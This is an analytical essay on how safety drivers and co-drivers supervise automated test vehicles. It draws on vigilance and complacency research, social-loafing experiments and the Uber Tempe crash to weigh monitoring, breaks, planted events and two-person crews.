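According to the 2010 review, participants whose software had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose software had variable reliability caught about four-fifths. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. The variable-reliability group responded no more slowly and performed no worse on the other tasks. After the software failed completely, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

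This experiment showed that *consistent* automation makes people less watchful, though people often cite it as proof that more reliable automation does. Within the constant group, the researchers found no significant difference between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability. Each of those subgroups had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The instructions also matter. Participants were told to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, though they still had to catch whatever the software missed. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was.

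A safety driver who only has to watch the road is therefore more like Mackworth's participants, or people watching only the gauges, while a co-driver who also logs data and traces faults is more like the people who missed two-thirds of the failures.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so a reminder in the morning briefing is unlikely to be enough.

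All of these experiments took place in laboratories, with volunteers who could not hurt anyone by missing a signal. A test crew has more reason to pay attention, but has to do so for months.

### When the software gets better

Several factors should make people more likely to miss a failure as failures become rarer. A co-driver who expects one failure a week needs stronger evidence before treating a flickering label as a failure than one who expects ten a day. Most checks find nothing, so checking brings little reward. Crews also get less practice at recognising failures. More speculatively, Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that attention capacity itself shrinks when a task demands little.

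Most of the evidence links higher reliability to poorer monitoring. The NTSB cites research from 1982 that found poorer detection when systems seldom failed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task manually. However, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports an experiment with 16 employees of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, in which mind wandering was independent of reliability. A co-driver's mind may therefore wander even when they distrust the software.

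Failures occurred far more often in all of these experiments than they do in a mature prototype. Even the more reliable software in the gauge experiment left two malfunctions for the participant to catch every ten minutes. If an ADS averages 25 mph and makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, its crew will drive for 40 hours between errors.

For a test fleet, what counts is how often a failure gets past both the software and the crew. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, cite a calculation by Koopman and Osyk, who multiply the software's failure rate by the share of failures that the supervisor doesn't handle. The figures below are invented to show how this can work:

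| Software fails once every | Crew fails to handle | A failure gets past both once every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1% | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 20% | 5,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 50% | 20,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 100% | 100,000 miles |

In this example, testing is most dangerous in the middle of development. When software fails a tenth as often, testing becomes riskier only if the share of failures the crew doesn't handle grows more than tenfold. Here it grows from 1% to 20%. If it had grown only to 5%, the interval between unhandled failures would have doubled to 20,000 miles. That share can't exceed 100%, so good enough software eventually makes up for a crew that handles no failures at all.

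Real developers don't know the values in the middle column unless they measure them. A manager who sees takeovers fall by 90% can't tell from that figure whether the fleet matches the second row or is doing much better. The fall could even come partly from crews noticing less, as with event tags.

### Supervisors on real streets

Gerling Konrad and colleagues studied people in the safety driver's role outside the laboratory. Seven people took turns supervising an instrumented electric car on a route in Sydney, for 25 laps in total. An infrared camera recorded which way each person's head was turned. At a busy T-junction, the researchers compared head direction with the positions of the vehicles and pedestrians that the car had detected. An algorithm classed attention on each lap as "regular" or "low", depending on how many of those vehicles and pedestrians the person had turned towards.

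All seven people had regular attention on their first lap, and five of them had at least one later lap with low attention. The researchers describe a gradual decline as people grew more confident, but their table looks more like a single drop after the first lap, with four people low on the second lap and three on the third. If each person's low laps had come in a random order, the chance of all seven having regular attention on the first lap would have been only about 3%, so the drop is probably real.

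Why it happened is less clear because nobody drove the same laps manually for comparison. The cause could be growing familiarity with the junction rather than trust in the automation. The camera tracked heads, not eyes. The algorithm always splits the laps into two groups, so "low" means lower than on the other laps, not necessarily too low to be safe. The study did not test whether anyone missed a failure.

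Other recent work has examined ordinary drivers. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports more fatigue and underload at Level 3, based on brain recordings made on a test track. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) uses a simulator and notes that drivers already tend to watch the road less with ordinary driver assistance. Professional crews have training, rules and a supervisor, but they also spend far longer in the car than participants in an experiment.

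### How much checking is enough?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. An operator can sensibly check a gauge less often if it has almost always been normal, and spend the time on something else. Even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will occasionally miss a failure, so a miss alone doesn't prove complacency. An investigator must establish how often the operator should have checked before calling them complacent. Otherwise, the label serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in words that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes from their paper.

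SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, adds that the best checking rate for someone who supervises a system is very difficult to define. One attempt is *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which models a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task and assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. According to the model, people in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they should have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would be expected to make them less efficient.

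In the model, the best checking strategy was also the same whatever the automation's reliability. This makes sense for a driver, because the longest safe look away depends mainly on how fast a hazard develops. Suppose a hazard gives the driver two seconds to start braking, the lower of the NTSB's figures for Tempe. A look away of 1.5 seconds leaves at least half a second to start braking, though that may be too little. Vasquez's longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, and she would have looked up too late to brake for a hazard that appeared in the first 24.5.

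By this standard, ten looks of 1.5 seconds are much safer than one look of 15 seconds, although the total is the same. A developer can therefore limit the length of a single look without working out the ideal checking rate. Moray and Inagaki's argument still applies to much of the console. A co-driver can reasonably check the disk space every 15 minutes, but needs to check the planned path far more often when approaching a crossing.

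Constant watching tires the operator, but the pedestrian suffers most if the operator misses something. A checking rate that seems sensible to the operator may be far too low once the pedestrian's risk is included.

### Does the word blame the operator?

Green calls automation complacency "folk psychology". He objects that the NASA definition explains one invisible mental state by two others, self-satisfaction and an unjustified assumption. He also thinks that investigators reason in a circle when they blame the crash on the operator's complacency and then cite the crash as evidence that she was complacent. In his view, 72 routine laps are enough to explain the loss of vigilance, and the word "complacency" only adds the suggestion that the fault lay in Vasquez's state of mind rather than in the task Uber had designed.

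He supports the charge of bias with a 2009 analysis of 27 accidents investigated by the NTSB, which named a human as the cause in 26 of them. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) lend him some theoretical support in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, where they argue that perfect vigilance is impossible. If they are right, a test programme that depends on perfect vigilance has a design fault.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who infers complacency from a crash. It fails if complacency is defined by behaviour and there is separate evidence of checking, such as gaze recordings. The gauge experiment also tested a falsifiable prediction, that detection would be worse when reliability was constant than when it varied.

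Separate terms are also useful because the two problems have different remedies. Shorter watches should help with the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured, but if a co-driver has learned that checking never finds anything, the developer has to make checking worthwhile.

Green asks how many laps Vasquez would have needed before the NTSB considered her assumption justified. The 72 earlier laps provide a partial answer. Even if none of them had involved a serious failure, the true failure rate could still have been as high as one in 24 laps, at 95% confidence. That was far too little evidence to justify looking away for 26.5 seconds, though it may well have felt like enough to her.

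He also argues that a pedestrian crossing there violated Vasquez's expectations. But she and other operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the ADS was driving, and Uber's training had covered them.

Green's criticism of the NTSB's probable cause still stands, but using the word "complacency" doesn't have to mean blaming the operator. The NTSB also used it in criticizing Uber, and a developer can use it in the same way, to name a predictable hazard that the developer has to control.

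### Cameras and video checks

After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The NTSB said only that this system and the return of a second operator began to address the problem, and its report has no figures on whether people looked away less.

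A chime alone might not have prevented the Tempe crash. Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact, so a chime after three seconds would have left her about one second to look up, understand the scene and brake hard enough to stop. Chimes and reports would have helped more earlier in the drive, when her many long looks would have set them off.

Drivers can defeat sensors that measure force on the steering wheel by placing an object on the wheel, as *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* points out. Cameras are harder to fool, but they only show where someone is looking, not whether the driver is thinking about the road or whether the co-driver is reading the console or just staring at it.

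Gerling Konrad and colleagues' method comes closer, because it checks whether the driver turned towards each detected object. A console could use it to warn that the driver has not looked towards a pedestrian on the left. But the method relies on the car's detections, so it would give no warning about a pedestrian the software had missed, which is when the crew's attention matters most.

Video review can catch habits that last for weeks. Uber seldom checked its video before the crash, and it recorded only the checks that found an infraction. It could therefore report that it had caught 18 people breaking its phone rule, but not how many checks it had made. Vasquez had even received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

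Regular checks would not have taken much time. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, or about 16 operators per supervisor. A supervisor who watched one random five-minute clip from each operator's shift would have needed at most 80 minutes a day. On the night of the crash, Vasquez spent about a third of the moving time looking down, so almost any clip would have shown the problem. An operator who used a phone on only one shift in ten would be harder to find. Even if every clip from a shift with phone use showed the phone, a supervisor would need to watch clips from 22 shifts for a 90% chance of seeing it.

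Operators should know that the video is checked at random, because the checks are meant to change what they do when nobody is reviewing it. Developers should also review video of the co-driver for long stretches without a glance outside. If supervisors use the clips only for punishment, crews will have a reason to hide lapses that engineers and trainers could learn from.

### Breaks, shift limits and changing seats

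Uber's old rules allowed up to ten hours of driving. Operators had to take a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours, and Uber recommended a 20-minute break after every 2.5 hours. The new rules limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two hours.

This is a sensible protection against fatigue, but it would not have helped in Tempe, where Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes and had had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before. The new rule also allows much longer watches than Mackworth's results suggest, since most of the decline in his test came after the first half-hour. Attention may last longer in a car because driving is more varied than watching a pointer, but the rule's two-hour limit is not evidence that it lasts that long.

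Changing seats could shorten each watch without stopping the test for long. Under a four-hour limit, two people qualified to drive could each spend half of an eight-hour shift at the wheel and half at the console. Switching every hour would probably be better for attention than switching once at midday, but the crew would have to stop somewhere safe each time.

The evidence that changing seats helps is indirect. Mackworth's participants recovered when they rested, whereas a driver who moves to the console starts another watching task. The change might relieve boredom without restoring attention. A developer could test this by comparing detection just before and just after each change.

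### Planted events

Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and to measure how many of the fakes they catch. A test fleet could do something similar. This might help, because people in the gauge experiment stayed more alert when the software's reliability varied, and those who had become inattentive improved after it failed completely.

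To reward the co-driver for looking outside, a colleague can hold up a numbered card at an unannounced place on the pavement for the co-driver to report when traffic allows. This is safer than planting a driving fault on a public road or showing a fake fault on the console, which could lead to an unnecessary takeover. The exercise doesn't test whether the co-driver compares the road with the screen. To test that, the crew could watch replays in the office with some markers removed.

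If a co-driver catches 18 of 20 planted events, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so a developer would have to combine results from many crews before concluding that an update had made them less watchful. Crews may also learn to recognise the planted events. If these are much more common than real failures, the measured detection rate will overstate how often crews catch real failures.

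### Giving the crew something to do

An active task can keep people alert, but it can also distract them from monitoring. In a study of pilots by Casner and Schooler, which the University of California, Santa Barbara reported, talking to controllers and setting up the aircraft's systems reduced fatigue but also caused pilots to miss important events. Even when nothing interrupted them, the pilots did not devote themselves entirely to monitoring.

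Conversation unrelated to the drive may also keep a co-driver awake, but it doesn't give either person a reason to watch the road. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) examined whether a talking computer assistant could reduce fatigue in people supervising a Level 3 car. The researchers told participants not to chat with the safety driver, because ordinary conversation could also have affected the fatigue measurements.

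Call-outs are a better choice because a crew member has to look at the road to make them. When the driver says "Cyclist right" and the co-driver answers "On screen", the driver should have checked the road and the co-driver the display. Reviewers can also use the audio recording to count how often the co-driver answered late or wrongly.

The same exchange can become automatic, with the co-driver saying "On screen" without looking. Planted events can expose this. If a replay omits the cyclist and the co-driver still answers "On screen", the call-out has stopped working as a check. Too many call-outs would make this more likely, so crews should save them for crossings, merges and objects near the planned path rather than name every parked car.

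## Whether two observers are safer than one

The usual safety argument for a co-driver is that each crew member sometimes misses a failure, but the two will seldom miss the same one because their misses are independent. Research on vigilance and complacency leaves little doubt that people miss things, so the argument depends on whether the two people's misses are independent.

Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of failures. Two independent observers would both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so together they would find 96%. This assumes that each stays as watchful as they would be alone. If sharing the task cuts each person's detection rate to 60%, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the pair finds 84%.

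Shared causes of error lower the pair's detection rate further. Suppose one failure in ten is invisible to both observers. If each finds 60% of all failures, each finds two-thirds of the visible ones. The pair then misses one-ninth of the visible failures and finds 80% of the total, no more than one person finds working alone.

| Assumption | Each person finds | Together they find | Nobody finds |
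|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | – | 20% |
| Two people, independent, full effort | 80% | 96% | 4% |
| Two people, independent, less effort | 60% | 84% | 16% |
| Two people, less effort, a tenth of failures invisible to both | 60% | 80% | 20% |

### Causes that two people share

*Redundancy Killers*, an engineering paper, describes how a backup can fail along with the part it backs up, either because one failure triggers the other or because an outside event causes both. Either can happen to a crew. If the driver says "clear" too soon, the co-driver may not bother to look. Low sun or a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both front seats. A co-driver who relies on the console will also tend to miss whatever the software has missed.

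Two people's errors can be close to independent if they work apart. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. Some worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but could not see their partner's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets. The pairs found 71%, compared with the roughly 64% expected from two people working independently at the solo rate.

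The pairs did better than predicted because their two members individually found 50% and 46%, somewhat more than the solo inspectors, though that difference could be due to chance. Two independent people with those rates would together find about 73%, so the members' misses were roughly independent.

However, the study's design made that result likely. The partners' computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards, whereas a safety driver and a co-driver sit side by side and talk. The pairs also raised almost twice as many false alarms as people working alone, and in a car a false alarm can lead to unnecessary hard braking.

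The results are less favourable in real mammography, where two radiologists often read the same images. Some of the studies that Cymek reviews found a small increase in detected cancers. Others found no difference, or an increase that came with many more false alarms.

### Checking less because someone else is checking

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when a task is shared and individual contributions are not visible. For example, people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Members of a test crew might likewise check automation less when they share the task.

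*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a 2016 experiment in Berlin in which 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and checked an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some worked alone. Others were told that a partner behind a partition was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the pair's combined result would count.

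On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses (78%), and people with a partner each checked 85 (59%). Pairs covered 125 (87%), counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked. These figures are close to the 80%, 60% and 84% in the example above.

The difference between the pairs and the people working alone was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. But the study probably had only nine pairs, too few to rule out a useful gain. If the difference was real, having a partner cut the share of unchecked diagnoses from 22% to 13%.

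More worryingly, most of the pairs' advantage disappeared during the experiment, which was a tenth as long as an eight-hour shift. The pairs were clearly ahead for the first eight minutes, but after that people working alone checked more and people with partners checked slightly less.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured people's checking but not their detection of failures. Cymek's two later experiments, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), measured both checking and how many failures people found. Participants again had several tasks, including monitoring and cross-checking automation, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner were told that only the team's performance would be evaluated, while others expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

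Team members who expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the combined result of two such partners was no better than that of one person. Team members who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their teams did better than one person. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to produce this difference.

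Surprisingly, a loss of 25% cancelled the whole benefit of a second observer. If misses are independent, that happens only when a person alone finds at least 89% of failures. Either the people working alone found that many, or partners tended to miss the same failures.

Earlier research on flight crews had similar results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss an event that the automation had failed to report, and as likely to follow a wrong automated instruction. Training about automation bias reduced the following of wrong instructions but not the missing of unreported events, which is the error that matters in a silent failure. Loafing is a plausible explanation for the crews' results, but it is not established because the experiment did not record how much each person checked.

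Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough either. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on pilots in simulated flights, it made no significant difference. Pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

People also seem to loaf more when their partner is reliable. In a study Cymek describes, people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked it first, but not when the colleague was less reliable.

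One of the two observers can be a machine, as with a console. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to inspect circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot was right about 95% of the time but missed five defects near the end. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups had uncovered nearly the whole surface of each board, so the researchers suspect that students working with the robot looked less attentively. A co-driver might look at a pedestrian the software has missed and not register her, and a gaze camera would not detect the lapse.

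### From laboratory pairs to a test car

The laboratory pairs shared one task, whereas a safety driver and a co-driver have different ones. This should reduce loafing, because people loaf more when their contributions duplicate each other, and only the co-driver can read out the planned path. But it also makes the calculated benefit of a second observer less reliable, because a co-driver who is looking at the console is not watching the road.

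In the laboratory, a failure counted as found if either partner found it, but a co-driver who spots a hazard usually has to get the driver to act. Suppose a driver alone handles 80 of 100 failures. Of the 20 the driver misses, the co-driver notices ten and warns the driver in time about six, and the driver acts on five of those warnings. The crew then handles 85 failures. It would handle 96 if the co-driver also caught 80 of the 100, independently of the driver, and detection by either person were enough.

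This gain is easy to lose. If the driver relaxes because someone else is watching and handles only 73 failures alone, the crew as a whole is back to about 80. If the driver's own rate fell by a quarter, as in the laboratory, the crew would handle 70, ten fewer than a fully attentive driver alone. An idle co-driver adds nothing, but a driver who counts on the co-driver to watch the road can make the crew worse than one person. (These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them in a test fleet.)

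It is hard to tell whether loafing would be stronger or weaker in a real car. A crew has much more at stake than students in an hour-long experiment, but the students knew that researchers were watching them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Linda Onnasch, who co-wrote the circuit-board study, expects motivation to drop more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and much test driving fits that description.

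### Uber removes the second operator and brings one back

When Vasquez joined Uber in the summer of 2017, its test cars carried two operators. One sat at the wheel, and the other, called an event tagger, used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. According to the NTSB, the second operator also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the operations centre. Uber trained people for both seats.

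In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that its new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person, and that one-person crews let it run more test cars. Vasquez, who had started her training as an event tagger, began working alone on 25 October.

The tablet reduced the need for help with tagging, but the second operator had also been watching the car. The NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified the work, but concluded that a lone operator had more to do than before because using the tablet meant looking away from the road. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy by removing the second operator, who could detect a hazard and act on it, and whose presence reminded the driver of their responsibilities. The loss mattered more because Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking and seldom checked its cabin video.

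Uber wanted to run more cars, but a shortage of operators does not seem to have forced it to leave the second seat empty on the night of the crash. It had 254 operators in Tempe for 40 cars. They worked in ten teams, and the published schedule had three of those teams on shift at 9:58 p.m. that Sunday. If the teams were equal in size, about 76 operators were on duty, almost two for every car. Absences and breaks would have lowered that number, and Uber may have been planning for a larger fleet.

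A co-driver would have had very little time to warn Vasquez about Herzberg. Noticing that Vasquez kept looking down would have been much easier, and a co-driver could have done so on the first lap and told her to put the phone away. Uber also encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but once Vasquez drove alone, no colleague was in the car to see her break them.

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two "mission specialists" in each car. The one at the wheel was mainly responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The other tagged events and also monitored both the road and the ADS. Their training included communicating with each other while the ADS was driving.

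The later record cannot show how much the second person helped. Uber had also slowed its cars, installed attention cameras and left Volvo's emergency braking on, so any improvement could have come from those changes.

### When a second person helps

The driver should watch the road as if the other seat were empty. Uber's later rules came close to this by leaving tagging to the co-driver. The co-driver's duty to be a "redundant monitor" was vaguer, and it would be hard to tell whether someone had neglected it. It is better to give the co-driver specific checks that the driver cannot easily do alone, such as reading the planned path before every crossing and noticing whether the driver is looking up.

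Each crew member's performance also has to be visible. Uber's new cameras monitored only the driver's attention, so the co-driver was still in much the same position as the laboratory participants who expected no individual feedback. A developer could give both crew members their own results from replay tests and recorded call-outs. The findings on pilots suggest that this will work better if crews come to feel responsible for their own checking than if a manager merely tells them they are.

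The co-driver should be required to speak up, not just allowed to. In interview studies that Cymek cites, hospital staff who double-checked drug doses tended to defer to authority. A trainee co-driver beside an experienced driver may do the same, particularly if the problem is the driver's own behaviour. A fixed rule makes speaking up less awkward because the driver has no reason to take it as personal criticism. For example, the rule could require the co-driver to say "road" whenever the driver looks down for more than two seconds.

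None of this helps if the driver doesn't listen. Cymek and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that people work hard at a shared task only if they expect their effort to make a difference. A co-driver whose warnings get no response will probably give fewer of them. A supervisor can use the audio recording and the log to check how often and how quickly the driver answered call-outs, and so spot a driver who has stopped listening.

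### Conversation and cost

A second person can also distract the driver. In the Level 3 simulator study by Large and colleagues, some drivers and passengers watched videos together or competed at phone games, which delayed or disrupted the return to manual driving. Other passengers helped with the route and kept the driver awake. These pairs were free to behave as they liked, so a professional crew should do better, though two bored people who get on well could still distract each other for hours.

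The research on manual driving that Large and colleagues review is similarly mixed. Talking to passengers is among the distractions drivers report most often, but passengers tend to stop talking when the driver approaches a complex junction. A person on the phone can't do this because they can't see the road. Drivers also use the radio and electronic devices less when they have a passenger, which supports the NTSB's view that a second person can restrain the driver just by being present. A ban on all conversation would be hard to enforce, and a crew that never talks may be slow to speak when it matters. A more practical rule is to stop talk unrelated to the driving before junctions, crossings and roadworks.

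A second observer roughly doubles the crew cost per hour of driving. If the developer needs somebody to tag events anyway, much of that money pays for data, and the safety benefit adds little expense. If software can do most of the tagging, the developer has to justify the second observer mainly on safety and should compare that option with other measures. For example, Volvo's factory braking system did well in simulations of the Tempe crash, and its performance does not decline during a shift as an observer's attention can.

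Using one-person crews to save on staff can also increase a fleet's total risk, because the same number of operators can run twice as many cars. In the example above, a lone driver fails to handle 20 of 100 failures and a two-person crew fails to handle 15. If the developer uses the freed staff to drive twice as far, it will have 40 unhandled failures instead of 15. The risk per mile rises by a third, but the risk to people along the test routes nearly triples.

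Before removing the co-driver, a developer could search its logs for co-driver warnings that reached the driver before the driver began to react. If it found 12 useful warnings in 3,000 hours, a lone driver would face such a situation without help about once every 250 hours. The true rate could be higher, because the logs cannot show how often the co-driver's presence kept the driver from picking up a phone.
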